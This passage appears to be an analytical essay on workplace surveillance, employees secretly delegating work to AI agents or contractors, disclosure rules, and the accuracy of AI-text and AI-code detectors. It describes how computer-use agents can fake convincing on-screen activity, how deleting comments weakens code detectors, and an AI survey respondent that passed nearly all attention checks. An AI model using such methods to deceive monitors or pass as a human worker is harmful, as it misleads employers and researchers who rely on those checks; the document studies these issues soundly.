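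Some evidence supports monitoring by employers, but most of it concerns checks on the work itself. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes an experiment with 768 American telemarketers who earned bonuses for pledges to a charity. Managers phoned some donors to confirm the pledges, and when they made these checks look laxer than they were, some callers cheated. *The Invisible Eye?* (Bhave, 2014) found that more frequent assessments in call centres were associated with better calls. In both cases managers checked what a call centre produces, pledges and conversations, whereas keystroke counts are much less closely related to what most jobs produce.

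### When an AI agent moves the mouse

Activity is evidence of work only if it is harder to produce without working. Suppose 95% of honest staff show a full day of activity and 20% of idle staff manage to fake one. An honest worker is then nearly five times as likely as an idle one to show a full day. If a new tool lets 95% of idle staff fake one, a full day of activity no longer helps distinguish the two groups.

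Mouse jigglers already made simple activity counters unreliable as evidence that an employee was working, but a screenshot would still show the same unchanged spreadsheet all afternoon. AI agents that use a computer as a person does make screenshots unreliable too. They read the screen, open programs, click and type, so the screenshots show real work for the right employer.

Developers are working to make agents use computers more as people do. In April 2026 Meta began recording mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on its American employees' computers, according to Fortune's *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI* (2026). The company wanted to teach its models everyday skills they lacked, such as choosing from dropdown menus. A spokesperson said the models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers, according to LeadDev's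 *Meta is watching workers' clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026). Meta's aim was to build useful assistants, but an agent trained on such records would also produce activity that looks more like a person's.

Activity measures may even start to rank careless workers above careful ones. A worker who uses AI heavily and checks all of its output spends long stretches reading and barely touches the keyboard. Software that ranks by activity will place this worker below one who lets an agent keep the screen busy all day without reading what it produces.

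Companies that sell monitoring software now offer to detect AI agents too. Teramind's *Govern Your AI Workforce with Total Visibility* advertises software that spots agents by their "impossible speed", such as hundreds of commands run in quick succession, and logs every click they make in a browser. Larridin, another vendor, says some rival products still record only human activity.

These are sales claims, and Teramind's page gives no error rates. Speed is a sensible sign of an agent that nobody has tried to hide, and it could catch careless workers and insecure tools. But an agent can work slowly, and an employee can run one on a private computer and copy the results by hand. Hubstaff's *7 Tools That Help Teams Monitor AI Usage at Work in 2026* reports from its own monitoring that AI takes up 4% of work time. Even if accurate, this figure is a poor measure of how much of the work AI does,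 because an agent can finish a morning's work in a few minutes.

### The case for watching and the case against

Employers have reasonable grounds for some monitoring. They pay for work time they can't observe, and they are responsible for customers' data on computers in workers' homes. Login records and device logs helped Huntress confirm its suspicions about several likely North Korean workers. Monitoring can also protect workers. Scientific American reports that an Australian mining company cut fatigue-related accidents to almost zero with headbands that track brainwaves.

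Many workers accept that an employer may check on them but object to how much data it collects and to having no say. Hale (2026) reports in *Now is the time for employers to be open* that employees want companies to declare what they track. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, argues in *Worker Privacy* that consent means little when the alternative is losing the job.

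Measures can also penalise good work. Bussewitz (2026), in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, reports that managers tracked the length of pharmacist Lannie Duong's appointments and told her to make them shorter. She saw patients with chronic illnesses, often through an interpreter, which makes a conversation longer however good the pharmacist is.

*Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026), a study by researchers from Vanderbilt, Northeastern and Berkeley, examined nine widely used monitoring products and found that all nine passed identifying information about workers to other companies. Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026) counts 121 instances of this sharing, with Meta among the recipients.

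Meta's own programme ran into the same problem. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against it, worried about passwords, immigration documents and training their replacements, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta then let staff pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time. It suspended the programme after an engineer found that people across the company could open the data, including private conversations. *Labor as Capital*, a working paper, explains why the fear of replacement is reasonable. A company used to have a worker's expertise only while the worker stayed, but detailed records of how people do their jobs let it build that expertise into AI it owns.

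### What the law allows

European data protection law requires employers to have a lawful reason for monitoring and to collect no more data than they need. The French regulator, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million in December 2023, partly for timing workers' pauses between scans to the minute. A year later it fined a small property company €40,000 over software that took regular screenshots and counted an employee as inactive after a few minutes without typing or moving the mouse. The CNIL objected that people also work in meetings and on the phone, so the software could not measure working time reliably.

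In guidance published in October 2023, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office told employers to inform staff about monitoring, use the least intrusive method that works, and assess the risks before introducing tools such as keystroke logging. It also warned that people expect more privacy at home than in an office. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record attendance, because the company had not shown why less intrusive means such as identity cards would not work.

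American law requires much less of employers. Since 2022, New York has required private employers to give new staff written notice that they monitor email, phone or internet use, and Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws. These laws set hardly any limit on what an employer may collect once it has given notice.

Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports an OECD survey in which 67% of American firms used software to sanction workers, compared with 4% in Europe. Stan attributes this gap to the law, though rules on dismissal may matter as much as rules on data. The EU's AI Act may add little, because most of these tools, such as timers that raise an alarm after ten minutes without a keystroke, do not use AI.

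### Results, conversation and the office

Paying for results makes most activity tracking unnecessary. An employer that buys a finished report has no reason to care when the cursor moved or who else the writer works for. Someone still has to check the results, as the telemarketing company learned, and many jobs don't produce anything that a manager can price. Paying for results also doesn't establish who did the work.

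Regular conversation about the work reveals things that software cannot record. A manager can ask why the employee chose one method over another, or what would change if the client halved the budget. Someone who never read what an agent produced will struggle to answer, and so would a caller without technical skills, like Jasmine in the North Korean team. Dennerline also argues that unclear goals and rare check-ins do more damage than a lack of monitoring, and Clark reports earlier research by Lyons in which remote workers who talked regularly with their managers were more productive.

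Questioning eight staff about their work for half an hour each takes a manager four hours a week, a tenth of a 40-hour week. Employees can get some of the answers from live AI help, and an engineer with two jobs who writes all the code would pass easily. But the questions test whether employees are competent and can answer for their work, which none of the monitoring tools do, and most employees would rather discuss their work than have a camera on them all day.

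Some large companies, including Amazon and JPMorgan, have ordered office staff back five days a week. Clark reports that Lyons suggested disappointment with monitoring tools may be one reason for such orders. JPMorgan had watched its staff closely since before the pandemic with a system that employees nicknamed "Big Brother", according to *Bosses are freaked out you're working 2 jobs* (Bove, 2023).

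Office attendance is most useful for verifying identity, because colleagues see the same face every day. It also makes a second job harder to hide, though the Equifax employee worked one at his desk. It does little to show that employees do the work themselves, because an AI agent runs just as well on an office computer.

Someone who lives 45 minutes from the office and goes in five days a week spends seven and a half hours of that week travelling, and people who can't make the journey may have to leave. An employer that mainly wants to know who its staff are could ask for one day a month instead, which would cut that person's travel to an hour and a half a month. The visits would help confirm who they are only if somebody in the office works with them that day and would notice if a different person came the next time.

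## When using AI becomes having AI do the job

Even employers who see their staff every day have to decide how much of the job employees may hand over to AI. Judges have dealt with an older version of this problem for decades, because workers could already send another person in their place.

### The duty to do the work yourself

An employee normally owes the employer their own work, which lawyers call personal service. The classic English statement of this requirement is in the High Court of England and Wales' *Ready Mixed Concrete (South East) Ltd v Minister of Pensions* (1967). The company disputed a government decision that a driver who delivered its concrete in a lorry he was buying on credit was an employee for national insurance. Mr Justice MacKenna gave three conditions for a contract of employment. The worker agrees to provide their own work and skill for pay, accepts a sufficient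 degree of control, and agrees to nothing else that is inconsistent with being an employee. Someone who is free to have another person do the job does not meet the first condition, though a limited or occasional power to delegate may be acceptable.

Latimer could appoint another driver if the company agreed, and he and eight colleagues shared a relief driver for sickness and holidays. But the company could also insist that he drive, so the use of substitutes did not settle whether he was an employee. The court decided he was not, according to XpertHR's *Ready Mixed Concrete (South East) Ltd v Ministry of Pensions*. MacKenna gave most weight to the fact that Latimer supplied, maintained and ran the lorry at his own expense.

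Later cases concern how broad a right to send a substitute can be before the duty to work personally disappears. Gary Smith worked for Pimlico Plumbers in London under a contract that called him self-employed. If a more lucrative job came up, he could pass the one he had quoted for to another Pimlico plumber. In *Pimlico Plumbers Ltd and another v Smith* (2018), the UK Supreme Court agreed that he still owed personal service, because any replacement had to come from plumbers with the same heavy obligations to the company, much as if they were swapping shifts. Riders for the delivery company Deliveroo had a much broader right to appoint almost anyone to ride for them, and Deliveroo did not police it. The UK Supreme Court's *Independent Workers Union of Great Britain v Central Arbitration Committee* (2023) describes this right as, on its face, "totally inconsistent" with an employment relationship,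 which helped to defeat the riders' claim to trade union rights.

In these cases the courts were deciding who gets the protections that come with employment. Nobody had accused Smith or the riders of cheating, and the companies themselves argued that the worker need not turn up in person. The barrister Michael Ford objects to how well that argument has worked. In *Pimlico Plumbers Cutting the Gordian Knot of Substitution Clauses* (2018), he points out that wherever a substitution clause defeated a claim, the claimant had in fact done some of the work personally. The *Employment Relationship Recommendation, 2006 (No. 198)* from the ILO, the UN's labour agency, tells governments to look mainly at the facts of the work, whatever the contract calls it, and its suggested signs of employment include a requirement to do the work personally.

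American contract law starts from the opposite presumption for sales of goods. Under the rule in the New York State Senate's *Delegation of Performance; Assignment of Rights* (2014), a party may delegate its duties unless the two sides agreed otherwise or the buyer has a "substantial interest" in having the original party perform or control the work. The delegating party remains liable if the job goes wrong. Personal services are an exception. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Personal Services* (2016) gives the example of a famous singer who breaches the contract by sending an understudy to sing in *Carmen*, however well the understudy sings. A building firm, however, can hire plumbers and electricians without asking the customer.

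### The developer who paid someone in China

The best-known case of an employee secretly having someone else do their job became public in January 2013, when Verizon's security investigators described a software developer they called Bob. His employer, an American company that ran critical infrastructure, had noticed someone logging in from Shenyang, China, with Bob's credentials while Bob sat at his desk. The company suspected an intruder. On Bob's computer, investigators found hundreds of invoices from a Chinese contractor, whom he paid about a fifth of his six-figure salary to write his code. He had mailed the contractor the physical token needed to log in.

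Bob's browsing history suggested that he spent his days on Reddit, eBay and cat videos, then emailed his managers about the day's progress. His performance reviews praised him for writing clean code on time and called him the best developer in the building. He seemed to have the same arrangement with other companies. Verizon named neither Bob nor the employer, so outsiders have only its account.

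Bob went to the office every day and his work was excellent, but he failed on personal performance because a contractor did the work. He also failed on identity whenever the contractor logged in as him. The foreign login exposed the arrangement. In 2026, a developer could hand the same job to a coding agent on the company laptop without sending a login token abroad or leaving a connection from Shenyang.

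### Tool or substitute

None of the British judgments concerned AI, but *Pimlico Plumbers* distinguished getting help from being replaced. Some of the plumbers brought an apprentice or a mate, and they could call in a specialist for a skill they lacked. The UK Supreme Court held that "assistance in performance is not the substitution of performance", and that a plumber who brought in a specialist had not been replaced, because he continued to do the basic work. By analogy, a lawyer who has AI check the citations in a letter of advice is getting help, while one who forwards an AI agent's finished letter has stopped doing the basic work.

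The analogy may not hold, because everyone who might have replaced Smith was a person. Software can't sign a contract or owe anyone a duty, and a court could reasonably decide that only a person can be a substitute. German lawyers face the same question under section 613 of the Civil Code, which normally requires employees to do their work themselves rather than pass it to third parties. *Arbeitsrechtliche Aspekte beim Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz*, by the international law firm Hogan Lovells, frames the issue as whether AI is such a third party or merely an aid.

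If AI is an aid, how much it does still matters. In the *Ready Mixed Concrete* judgment, MacKenna said that a labourer who brings a few simple tools is still an employee, but a carrier who supplies everything needed to move the goods is selling transport, even if he must drive the vehicle himself. MacKenna also quoted an Australian judge who thought one owner-driver's contract was chiefly for "mechanical traction", whereas employment is essentially the supply of a person's work and skill.

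On this reasoning, a worker with a grammar checker resembles the labourer with a shovel. A freelancer who uses their own AI agents to do nearly everything and sells the results at a fixed price looks more like the carrier. The client is buying what the machinery produces, with a person to run it, and neither side has a complaint if both understand that. An AI system supplied by the employer suggests employment instead, since the ILO counts tools supplied by whoever requests the work as a sign of employment.

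The nearest court ruling on undisclosed AI use comes from Germany and concerns an expert witness. In November 2025 the Darmstadt Regional Court cut the fee of a specialist in oral and maxillofacial surgery to zero. According to heise online's *Court cancels fee*, large parts of his report came from AI, which the report did not indicate. But *Das auf der Grundlage von KI erstellte Gutachten vor Gericht*, a note on the case from the German trade publisher IWW, adds that the expert had not even produced the AI report himself. This makes the ruling partly about ordinary substitution. Courts also appoint experts for their personal judgement, so the case has more in common with the opera singer than with a payroll clerk.

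The decision was not yet final when IHK, the German chamber of industry and commerce, listed it in guidance for court experts. The guidance warns that experts who use AI extensively without disclosing it could lose their fee, be fined or both. A dispute with an ordinary employee would probably depend on narrower facts, such as whether the employer had a rule about AI and whether the worker lied when asked, which a tribunal can decide without defining an AI agent.

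### Whether hiding it deceives the employer

Many people think that, whatever the law says, it is wrong to hand in AI work as one's own. Their argument is roughly that the employer bought this person's work, that a worker who has AI do it has sent a substitute, and that hiding a substitute deceives the employer. Each claim is true only in some jobs.

Whether an employer is paying for a particular person to do the work depends on the job. An opera company that hires a singer clearly is. So are most employers who pay a salary, because they chose someone after interviews and are paying for more than the finished work. The argument is weakest for a freelancer on a fixed price, who may be more like a building firm that can hire plumbers.

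The claim that AI work is substitution fits two of the test cases well. A worker who secretly pays a contractor has a substitute in the ordinary sense, and so, in effect, does a worker who sends out an agent's work unread, since the worker contributed little except the request. The claim does not clearly fit the worker who checks and signs everything, and it fails where the employer ordered the AI use, because the worker is then following instructions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at one such firm, which had demanded a doubling of output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

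An employee told to use AI still has to read what it produces. But an employer that doubles the target without adding hours halves the time available for each change, so it is in a poor position to complain if some changes get only a quick glance.

Not mentioning AI deceives people only if it leaves them believing something false. In 2021 a manager who received a program could assume that a person had typed it, but that assumption is now unreasonable in much of the software industry. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports that 97.8% of the 447 Microsoft engineers studied used AI to generate code at least occasionally. An engineer there who doesn't mention AI misleads hardly anyone about the tools, but one who submits unread code misleads colleagues, because they take a submission to mean that somebody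 has looked at it. This is why the agent's unread work seems worse than the checked work, even though neither worker mentions AI.

The argument therefore works against the secret contractor, the worker who passes off unread work as checked, and the illustrator who was paid to draw by hand but did not. It is too broad as a rule about AI in general, and it does not apply to the engineer with two jobs who writes all the code.

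### Four places to draw the line

Suppose a worker has an agent write every sentence of a report on whether to close a shop, but chooses the question, rejects one set of figures as unreliable, and changes the recommendation after reading the first draft. A colleague asks an agent the same question and rewrites its answer in their own words. If we judge by how much of the text each person wrote, only the colleague did the work, which seems backwards.

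The share of the output that a worker produced used to be a fair proxy for personal work, because writing something usually meant thinking it through. It is also the easiest line to state in a policy, and the easiest to evade, by rephrasing the AI's text. Who made the decisions is a better test of personal performance, and it is close to the distinction between help and substitution in the plumbing case. This test is difficult to apply because approving a decision is easy to confuse with making one. An agent that analyses sales may leave out customers who returned their purchases without reporting it, and a worker who approves the result may never learn that there was a choice.

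Asking whether the worker could have done the job unaided tests competence. It distinguishes a translator who has AI draft a translation she could have done herself from one who doesn't know the language. But Bob may well have been able to write his own code, and he still didn't write it. Asking whether the worker can explain the result tests part of answerability. It is the most practical of the four tests, since a manager can do it in ten minutes, but a worker who carefully studied a contractor's code would pass.

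| Dividing line | Agent's work, unread | AI work, all checked and signed | Secret contractor's work, which the worker has studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the text or code | Substitution | Substitution | Substitution |
| Who made the decisions | Substitution | Mostly the worker's own | Substitution |
| Whether the worker could have done it | Open | Largely the worker's own | Open |
| Whether the worker can explain it | Substitution | The worker's own | The worker's own |

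Only the decisions test separates the checked AI work from both of the other cases, but it gives an odd result for the illustrator. Someone who directs an image generator through forty versions has made many decisions, yet a client who paid for a hand drawing still hasn't received one.

### What the buyer is paying for

In *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) of the University of Cambridge propose a standard they call constitutive human presence. Human presence is constitutive when a person's judgement, attention, accountability, authorship or participation in a relationship is part of what the buyer is paying for. It is incidental when the buyer wants the output and would not care how it was produced. The standard can handle work that people and AI do together, which they expect to be the usual case.

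One classification has three types of labour in which people pay for human presence. In relational presence labour, such as therapy, care and tutoring, the customer wants another person to choose to attend to them. Aesthetic provenance labour covers handmade pottery, bespoke tailoring and art, where buyers value the maker's effort and the object's origin. Accountability labour is the work of lawyers, doctors and licensed engineers, who can lose something if their judgement is bad. A job can involve more than one type. For example, a therapist offers a relationship and also carries legal responsibility.

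The standard works well for the illustrator, because the buyer was paying for a drawing made by hand. For quarterly figures, it treats the typing as incidental and the accountant's responsibility as possibly essential. Employers could use it to decide in advance which parts of a job staff may not hand over to AI. It would be harder to apply after a dispute, when an employer who had never thought about human authorship could easily claim to have been paying for it all along.

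Some buyers are also stricter than the standard. McGurk and Khachaturov cite auction experiments by Mandel and Imas in which even slight AI involvement disproportionately lowered the value of artworks. Buyers seemed to treat human origin as all or nothing, so a careful account of who did which part may not preserve much of an artwork's price.

McGurk and Khachaturov want reliable ways to prove human involvement, and their appendix uses a signalling model from economics to show when a "human-made" label is informative. Let π be the extra price buyers pay for the label, c_H the cost to a human maker of proving the work is human-made, and c_A the cost to an AI producer of claiming this falsely, including legal liability and damage to reputation. The label distinguishes the two kinds of producer when c_A > π > c_H. Suppose buyers pay $100 more for a human-made illustration, proof costs the illustrator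 $20, and a false claim costs an AI producer $150 on average. Then only the honest illustrator gains from using the label. If better imitation cuts the cost of a false claim to $60, both will use it. On a small job with a premium of $10, even the honest illustrator won't pay for proof.

They argue that the structure of the claim partly guarantees this condition, because the label becomes untrue when it is put on an AI-made object. That seems mistaken, because a false label has consequences for the person using it only if somebody is likely to discover that it is false.

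McGurk and Khachaturov also answer four objections. Some economists expect AI to help workers rather than undercut them. They agree that it can, but argue that a worker may become more productive and still lose bargaining power because many others can now produce similar work. Another objection is that sellers can fake authenticity. They reply that wealthy buyers will at first rely on makers they know, and that certifiers will appear when that is no longer enough. This is their weakest reply because it explains why people would want trustworthy certifiers but gives no evidence that certifiers will be able to keep up with the fakes.

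The third objection is that proving human involvement could mean constant surveillance. The proposal would record only the minimum needed to support a claim and would rule out monitoring workers' emotions. The last objection is that platforms might keep the extra money and poorer workers might not be able to afford certification. In response, the proposal would let workers move their records between platforms, require audits of any "humanness" scores and give workers a say in the rules.

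Their predictions about pay are conditional. They expect income to concentrate among the owners of AI infrastructure and a small group of workers whose human presence buyers can verify, while the pay advantage of ordinary knowledge work shrinks. By their own assessment, evidence supports the claim that AI makes standard cognitive work cheaper, but the loss of that pay advantage is plausible and not directly demonstrated. Labelling work as human-made raises prices in some fields, but there is no systematic evidence yet that high prices will increase demand for human work, as they do for some luxury goods. They also admit that industrialisation mostly lowered the earnings of skilled hand workers. A small market for human work at high prices could exist without employing many people.

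### Hidden use and the price of admitting it

Paid online surveys are perhaps the clearest case of work that is valuable only if a human does it, because a pollster has no use for an AI system's opinion about an election, however well written. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the attention checks that surveys use to catch careless or automated answers. Westwood's *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* shows what a dishonest participant could do, but does not measure how many participants do it.

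Surveys suggest that concealing AI use is common in ordinary jobs. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a study published in 2025, and 57% of employees said they hid their use of AI and presented AI-made work as their own. That figure combines hiding AI use with taking credit for its work. Someone who doesn't mention that a chatbot tidied an email is hiding AI use, but is hardly claiming its work as their own.

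People may hide AI use to keep the time it saves, or because others often think less of those who admit it. Butler and colleagues summarise thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in tasks from analytics to creative writing, in which people who disclosed AI use were trusted less than those who didn't. The loss of trust persisted when the AI had supposedly only proofread, and was smaller but still present among evaluators who liked technology. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) reports a finding by Reif and colleagues that people see employees who get help from AI as less competent, motivated and employable than those who get help from people.

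Workers appear to know that using AI can count against them. According to *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI when an evaluator could see how much they used it. They also penalized AI use when ranking profiles of fellow workers, so that someone whose answers were ten percentage points less accurate could still rank higher by having used AI less.

The penalty for disclosing AI use is not all prejudice. AI help makes good work weaker evidence of skill, so an evaluator hiring for judgement might sensibly lower a competence rating. Lowering the rating of the work itself makes less sense when the work is identical. A worker who uses AI without disclosing it keeps the full rating for both competence and work.

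The penalty may depend on whether the reviewer has adopted AI. Gai and colleagues studied code review at a large Chinese technology company, where engineers with AI help received 9% lower competence ratings. In their summary, Butler and colleagues report a penalty of 0.46 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings normally vary) among reviewers who had not adopted AI and 0.02 among those who had.

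Butler and colleagues tested the idea at Microsoft in October and November 2025. They had 447 engineers each review the same four pieces of code, with randomly varied notes stating whether the author was junior or senior and whether the author had used AI. The AI note made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or the author, and the study was large enough to have found a penalty the size of Gai's. Reviewers did, however, rate identical code as worse, less readable and less secure when they thought a junior engineer had written it.

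The result is encouraging, but Microsoft sells AI coding tools and its engineers are unusually comfortable with them. The researchers did not check whether each participant had noticed the AI note, though 28 of 238 comments on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest. A less encouraging possible explanation is that reviewers already assume everyone uses AI, so they learn nothing from a disclosure and may not believe a denial.

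### A rule that does not punish honesty

Where the penalty exists, a rule that requires workers to declare AI use can harm the people who obey it. Suppose 80 of 100 freelancers on a marketplace use AI, and half of those 80 say so. A client who wants to avoid AI turns down the 40 who admitted it and picks from the remaining 60, 40 of whom also use AI. The job probably goes to someone who hid their AI use, at the expense of those who were honest about it.

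Heavier punishment is a poor way to stop people from hiding AI use. If admitting it costs a freelancer $500 in lost work and there is a 5% chance that anyone discovers a lie, the penalty for lying has to exceed $10,000 before honesty is the better financial choice. Employers can seldom prove hidden AI use, as the next section discusses, so it is usually easier to reduce what workers lose by admitting it. The study *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) explains that freelancers have particular reason to keep quiet because their next job depends on public ratings and clients tend to value work less when they think it took little effort.

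A label that says only "made with AI" is a large part of the problem because it covers both a corrected comma and an unread report. Respondents quoted in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) feared that such a label would make people think they had done nothing. Those open to disclosure generally preferred to describe how they had used AI. Some colleagues want similar detail. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 118 of about 1,000 respondents wanted to know both that AI was used and how much it contributed. One asked colleagues to be clear about "what & how much you validated". Another 5% rejected special disclosure or thought that people who don't use AI should be the ones to explain themselves.

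A fairer rule would require everyone, whether or not they used AI, to state what a tool or another person produced in any important piece of work, what they decided themselves, and what they checked. A worker might report that an agent drafted the sales forecast, that they chose the growth assumptions and recalculated the three largest figures, and that nobody has checked the appendix. The reader then knows which parts still need checking. Someone who used no AI would also have to disclose an unchecked appendix, so the rule does not single out AI users.

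The employer would have to say beforehand which uses of AI it allows, and punish false statements more severely than an allowed use that somebody dislikes. Evaluators could also read the work before seeing how it was made. They could still draw conclusions about the author's skill, but it would be harder for them to mark down good work for its origin. The answers take a few minutes to write, and an AI system could invent them. A worker who lets it do so makes a specific false statement, which a manager can test by asking about the growth assumptions.

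None of this protects a freelancer from clients who dislike AI. Some have good reason, such as a client who wants a hand drawing, and they are entitled to get what they pay for. A marketplace could ask every client, before anyone applies, whether AI is acceptable and for which parts of the job. Freelancers who use AI openly would then lose unsuitable jobs, but they would not get bad reviews from clients who found out afterwards.

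## What the work and its making reveal about the author

Suppose an employee says they wrote a report themselves and used AI only to check the spelling, and their manager doubts it. The manager can examine the finished report or, if there is one, a record of how the employee made it. Either way, the manager needs to find out both whether a person wrote the report and whether that person was the employee. Even a perfect AI detector would not flag a report written entirely by the secret contractor in the test cases, because the contractor is a person.

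### Telling AI text from human text

Language models write text by repeatedly picking a likely next word, so the simplest detectors flag text whose words are highly predictable. Other detectors compare the probabilities that different language models give to the same words, or learn from many labelled examples of human and AI writing. They all produce a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which a text counts as AI-written. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also wrongly flags more human writing.

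People often write predictable text, especially in a second language, where they tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 test of seven AI detectors on English exam essays by Chinese students, in which one detector flagged nearly 98% of the essays as AI-written. Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, responded that its false positives differed between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Most work emails would be that short. The same paper reports anecdotal evidence that people and detectors also mistake autistic people's writing for AI.

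Native and non-native writers may also differ in their subjects and training, which makes such comparisons hard to interpret. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoided this problem by using 135,389 pairs of academic manuscripts from an editing service. Each pair contains a non-native author's original and a native-speaking editor's corrected version, made under company rules that forbade AI rewriting. The manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 predate ChatGPT, so any flag on them is a false positive. The share of these originals wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100% across the 13 detectors.

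| Detector | What it relies on | Originals wrongly flagged | Edited versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Predictability of the words | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | Labelled examples | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Language-model probabilities | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | Labelled examples | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | Comparison of language models | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The worst figures are probably partly due to badly chosen thresholds, because Park and colleagues ran every detector as published. The best figures don't prove much either, since a detector that never flagged anything would also score 0%. The same corrections made MAGE more lenient and Fast-DetectGPT stricter, which is more worrying for an employee. Whether an honest author came under suspicion could depend on which detector the employer used and whether a colleague had fixed the grammar. One of the three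 authors works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

The strongest systems now do far better. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading language models one text at a time and asked who had written it, with no web access or comparison samples. The main test used 36,427 peer reviews, student essays, news articles, stories and other texts from 24 public collections. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the entirely AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector. Of 9,687 English texts reliably known to be human-written, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

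Error rates were higher on new material. Carbon flagged 0.5% of recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, and some other models flagged up to 5%, though AI may have written a few of them. An employer that checked 10,000 human-written documents a year would wrongly flag about one at the main test's rate and about 50 at 0.5%. The collections also had no category for ordinary workplace documents such as status reports. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram and another for Google DeepMind, two of the companies whose systems did well in the test.

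A manager can now paste a report into a chatbot and ask whether AI wrote it, but the accuracy of the answer depends heavily on the chatbot. In a smaller sample, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model that anyone can download, mislabelled about 14% of the fully human texts.

### Why mixed work defeats a yes-or-no verdict

Most of these results concern text written entirely by a person or entirely by AI, but a lot of office work mixes the two. *HUMANLY* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that records how people write. The paper opens with four writing histories that a detector cannot reliably distinguish using only the final text.

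| How the text came about | What the final text leaves out | Who made most of the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A person drafts and AI polishes | How much the AI changed | The person |
| A person drafts and AI translates | The original draft | The person |
| A person writes in a style that resembles AI's | That no AI was involved | The person |
| AI drafts and a person polishes | That the draft came from AI | The AI |

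A detector is unfair to three of the writers if it labels all four "AI", and it misses the case an employer would most want to know about if it labels them all "human".

Identifying how a human and an AI each contributed to a text is much harder than telling purely human writing from purely AI writing. For a research competition, Marchitan, Creanga and Dinu (2025), in *Unibuc*, built programs to tell human from AI text, most of which were right about 99% of the time on development data. Their program for sorting texts into six kinds of human and AI contribution was right on only 51% of the test data.

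Newer models have narrowed this gap. Desai and colleagues tested separately whether models could identify who had the ideas and who wrote the prose. When a person supplied the ideas and AI wrote or reworked the prose, the six leading commercial models identified the prose as AI-written 77–81% of the time. When a person put a model's ideas into their own words, Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as AI-generated 98% of the time, but the other five did so only 30–80% of the time.

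Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as AI prose. Desai and colleagues counted any text that had passed through a language model, including a set in which the AI had typically changed 2% of the words. Pangram applies the label only to text that AI has edited more extensively. Two accurate detectors could therefore disagree about the same document. An employer would also have to know whether the AI's contribution broke a rule, which they cannot learn from the text.

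### Detecting AI in code

Programmers have less freedom than essayists, because code has to run. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, built a detector from two copies of a small code-writing model, one trained further on human code and the other on AI code. The detector compares the probabilities the two copies assign to each word or symbol in a file, and counts a higher probability from the AI-trained copy as evidence of AI.

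They set the detector to flag about 1% of human files. On 19,445 files from code collections created before 2022, it flagged only 0.55% to 0.81%, depending on the version. At the same setting, the best versions caught about 48% of the files that contained AI code. These versions did well when AI had written the whole file, but only modestly better than a program that labels every file human when AI had filled gaps inside human code.

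A manager would want to know which lines came from AI, but the detector is least reliable at identifying them. It wrongly flagged about 17% of human-written lines, so it would flag about 50 lines in a 300-line file written entirely by a person. Error rates also varied by programming language, and the worst was about ten times the average.

Much of the evidence came from comments, the notes that programmers leave in code for other people. Without them, one version caught 21% of the files with AI code instead of 47%. Anyone trying to hide AI use can delete the comments in seconds. Such cues can also mislead detectors. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) describes a detector that attributed a very short function by a human programmer to AI, partly because it had no comments, and took a heavily commented function by GPT-4 for human work.

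### Whether this particular person wrote it

Desai and colleagues found that a model can often name the human author of a text it has never seen. They tested this on 15,136 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the text of the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them. It also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments.

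The models can do this because they were trained on a lot of public writing by the people they name. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in a forum over the past year, and 2% of comments by users with none. It named none of the conference reviewers whom it rated as completely unfamiliar. Most employees have published little, so a model's failure to recognise them is not evidence that someone else did the work. But an employee with a long-running blog might be identifiable in a supposedly anonymous staff survey.

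Even a correct match leaves some doubt, because a well-known writer's style could appear in work they had no part in. Opus 5.5 imitated some Reddit users given only their usernames, and for 74 of the 166 accounts it knew best, it then attributed at least one of the imitations to the user it had imitated.

An employer usually has earlier work by the same employee, which is better evidence than a model's memory. Style comparison software estimates whether the same person wrote two texts. Some programs count thousands of features, such as word endings and punctuation, and others have a language model judge the pair directly.

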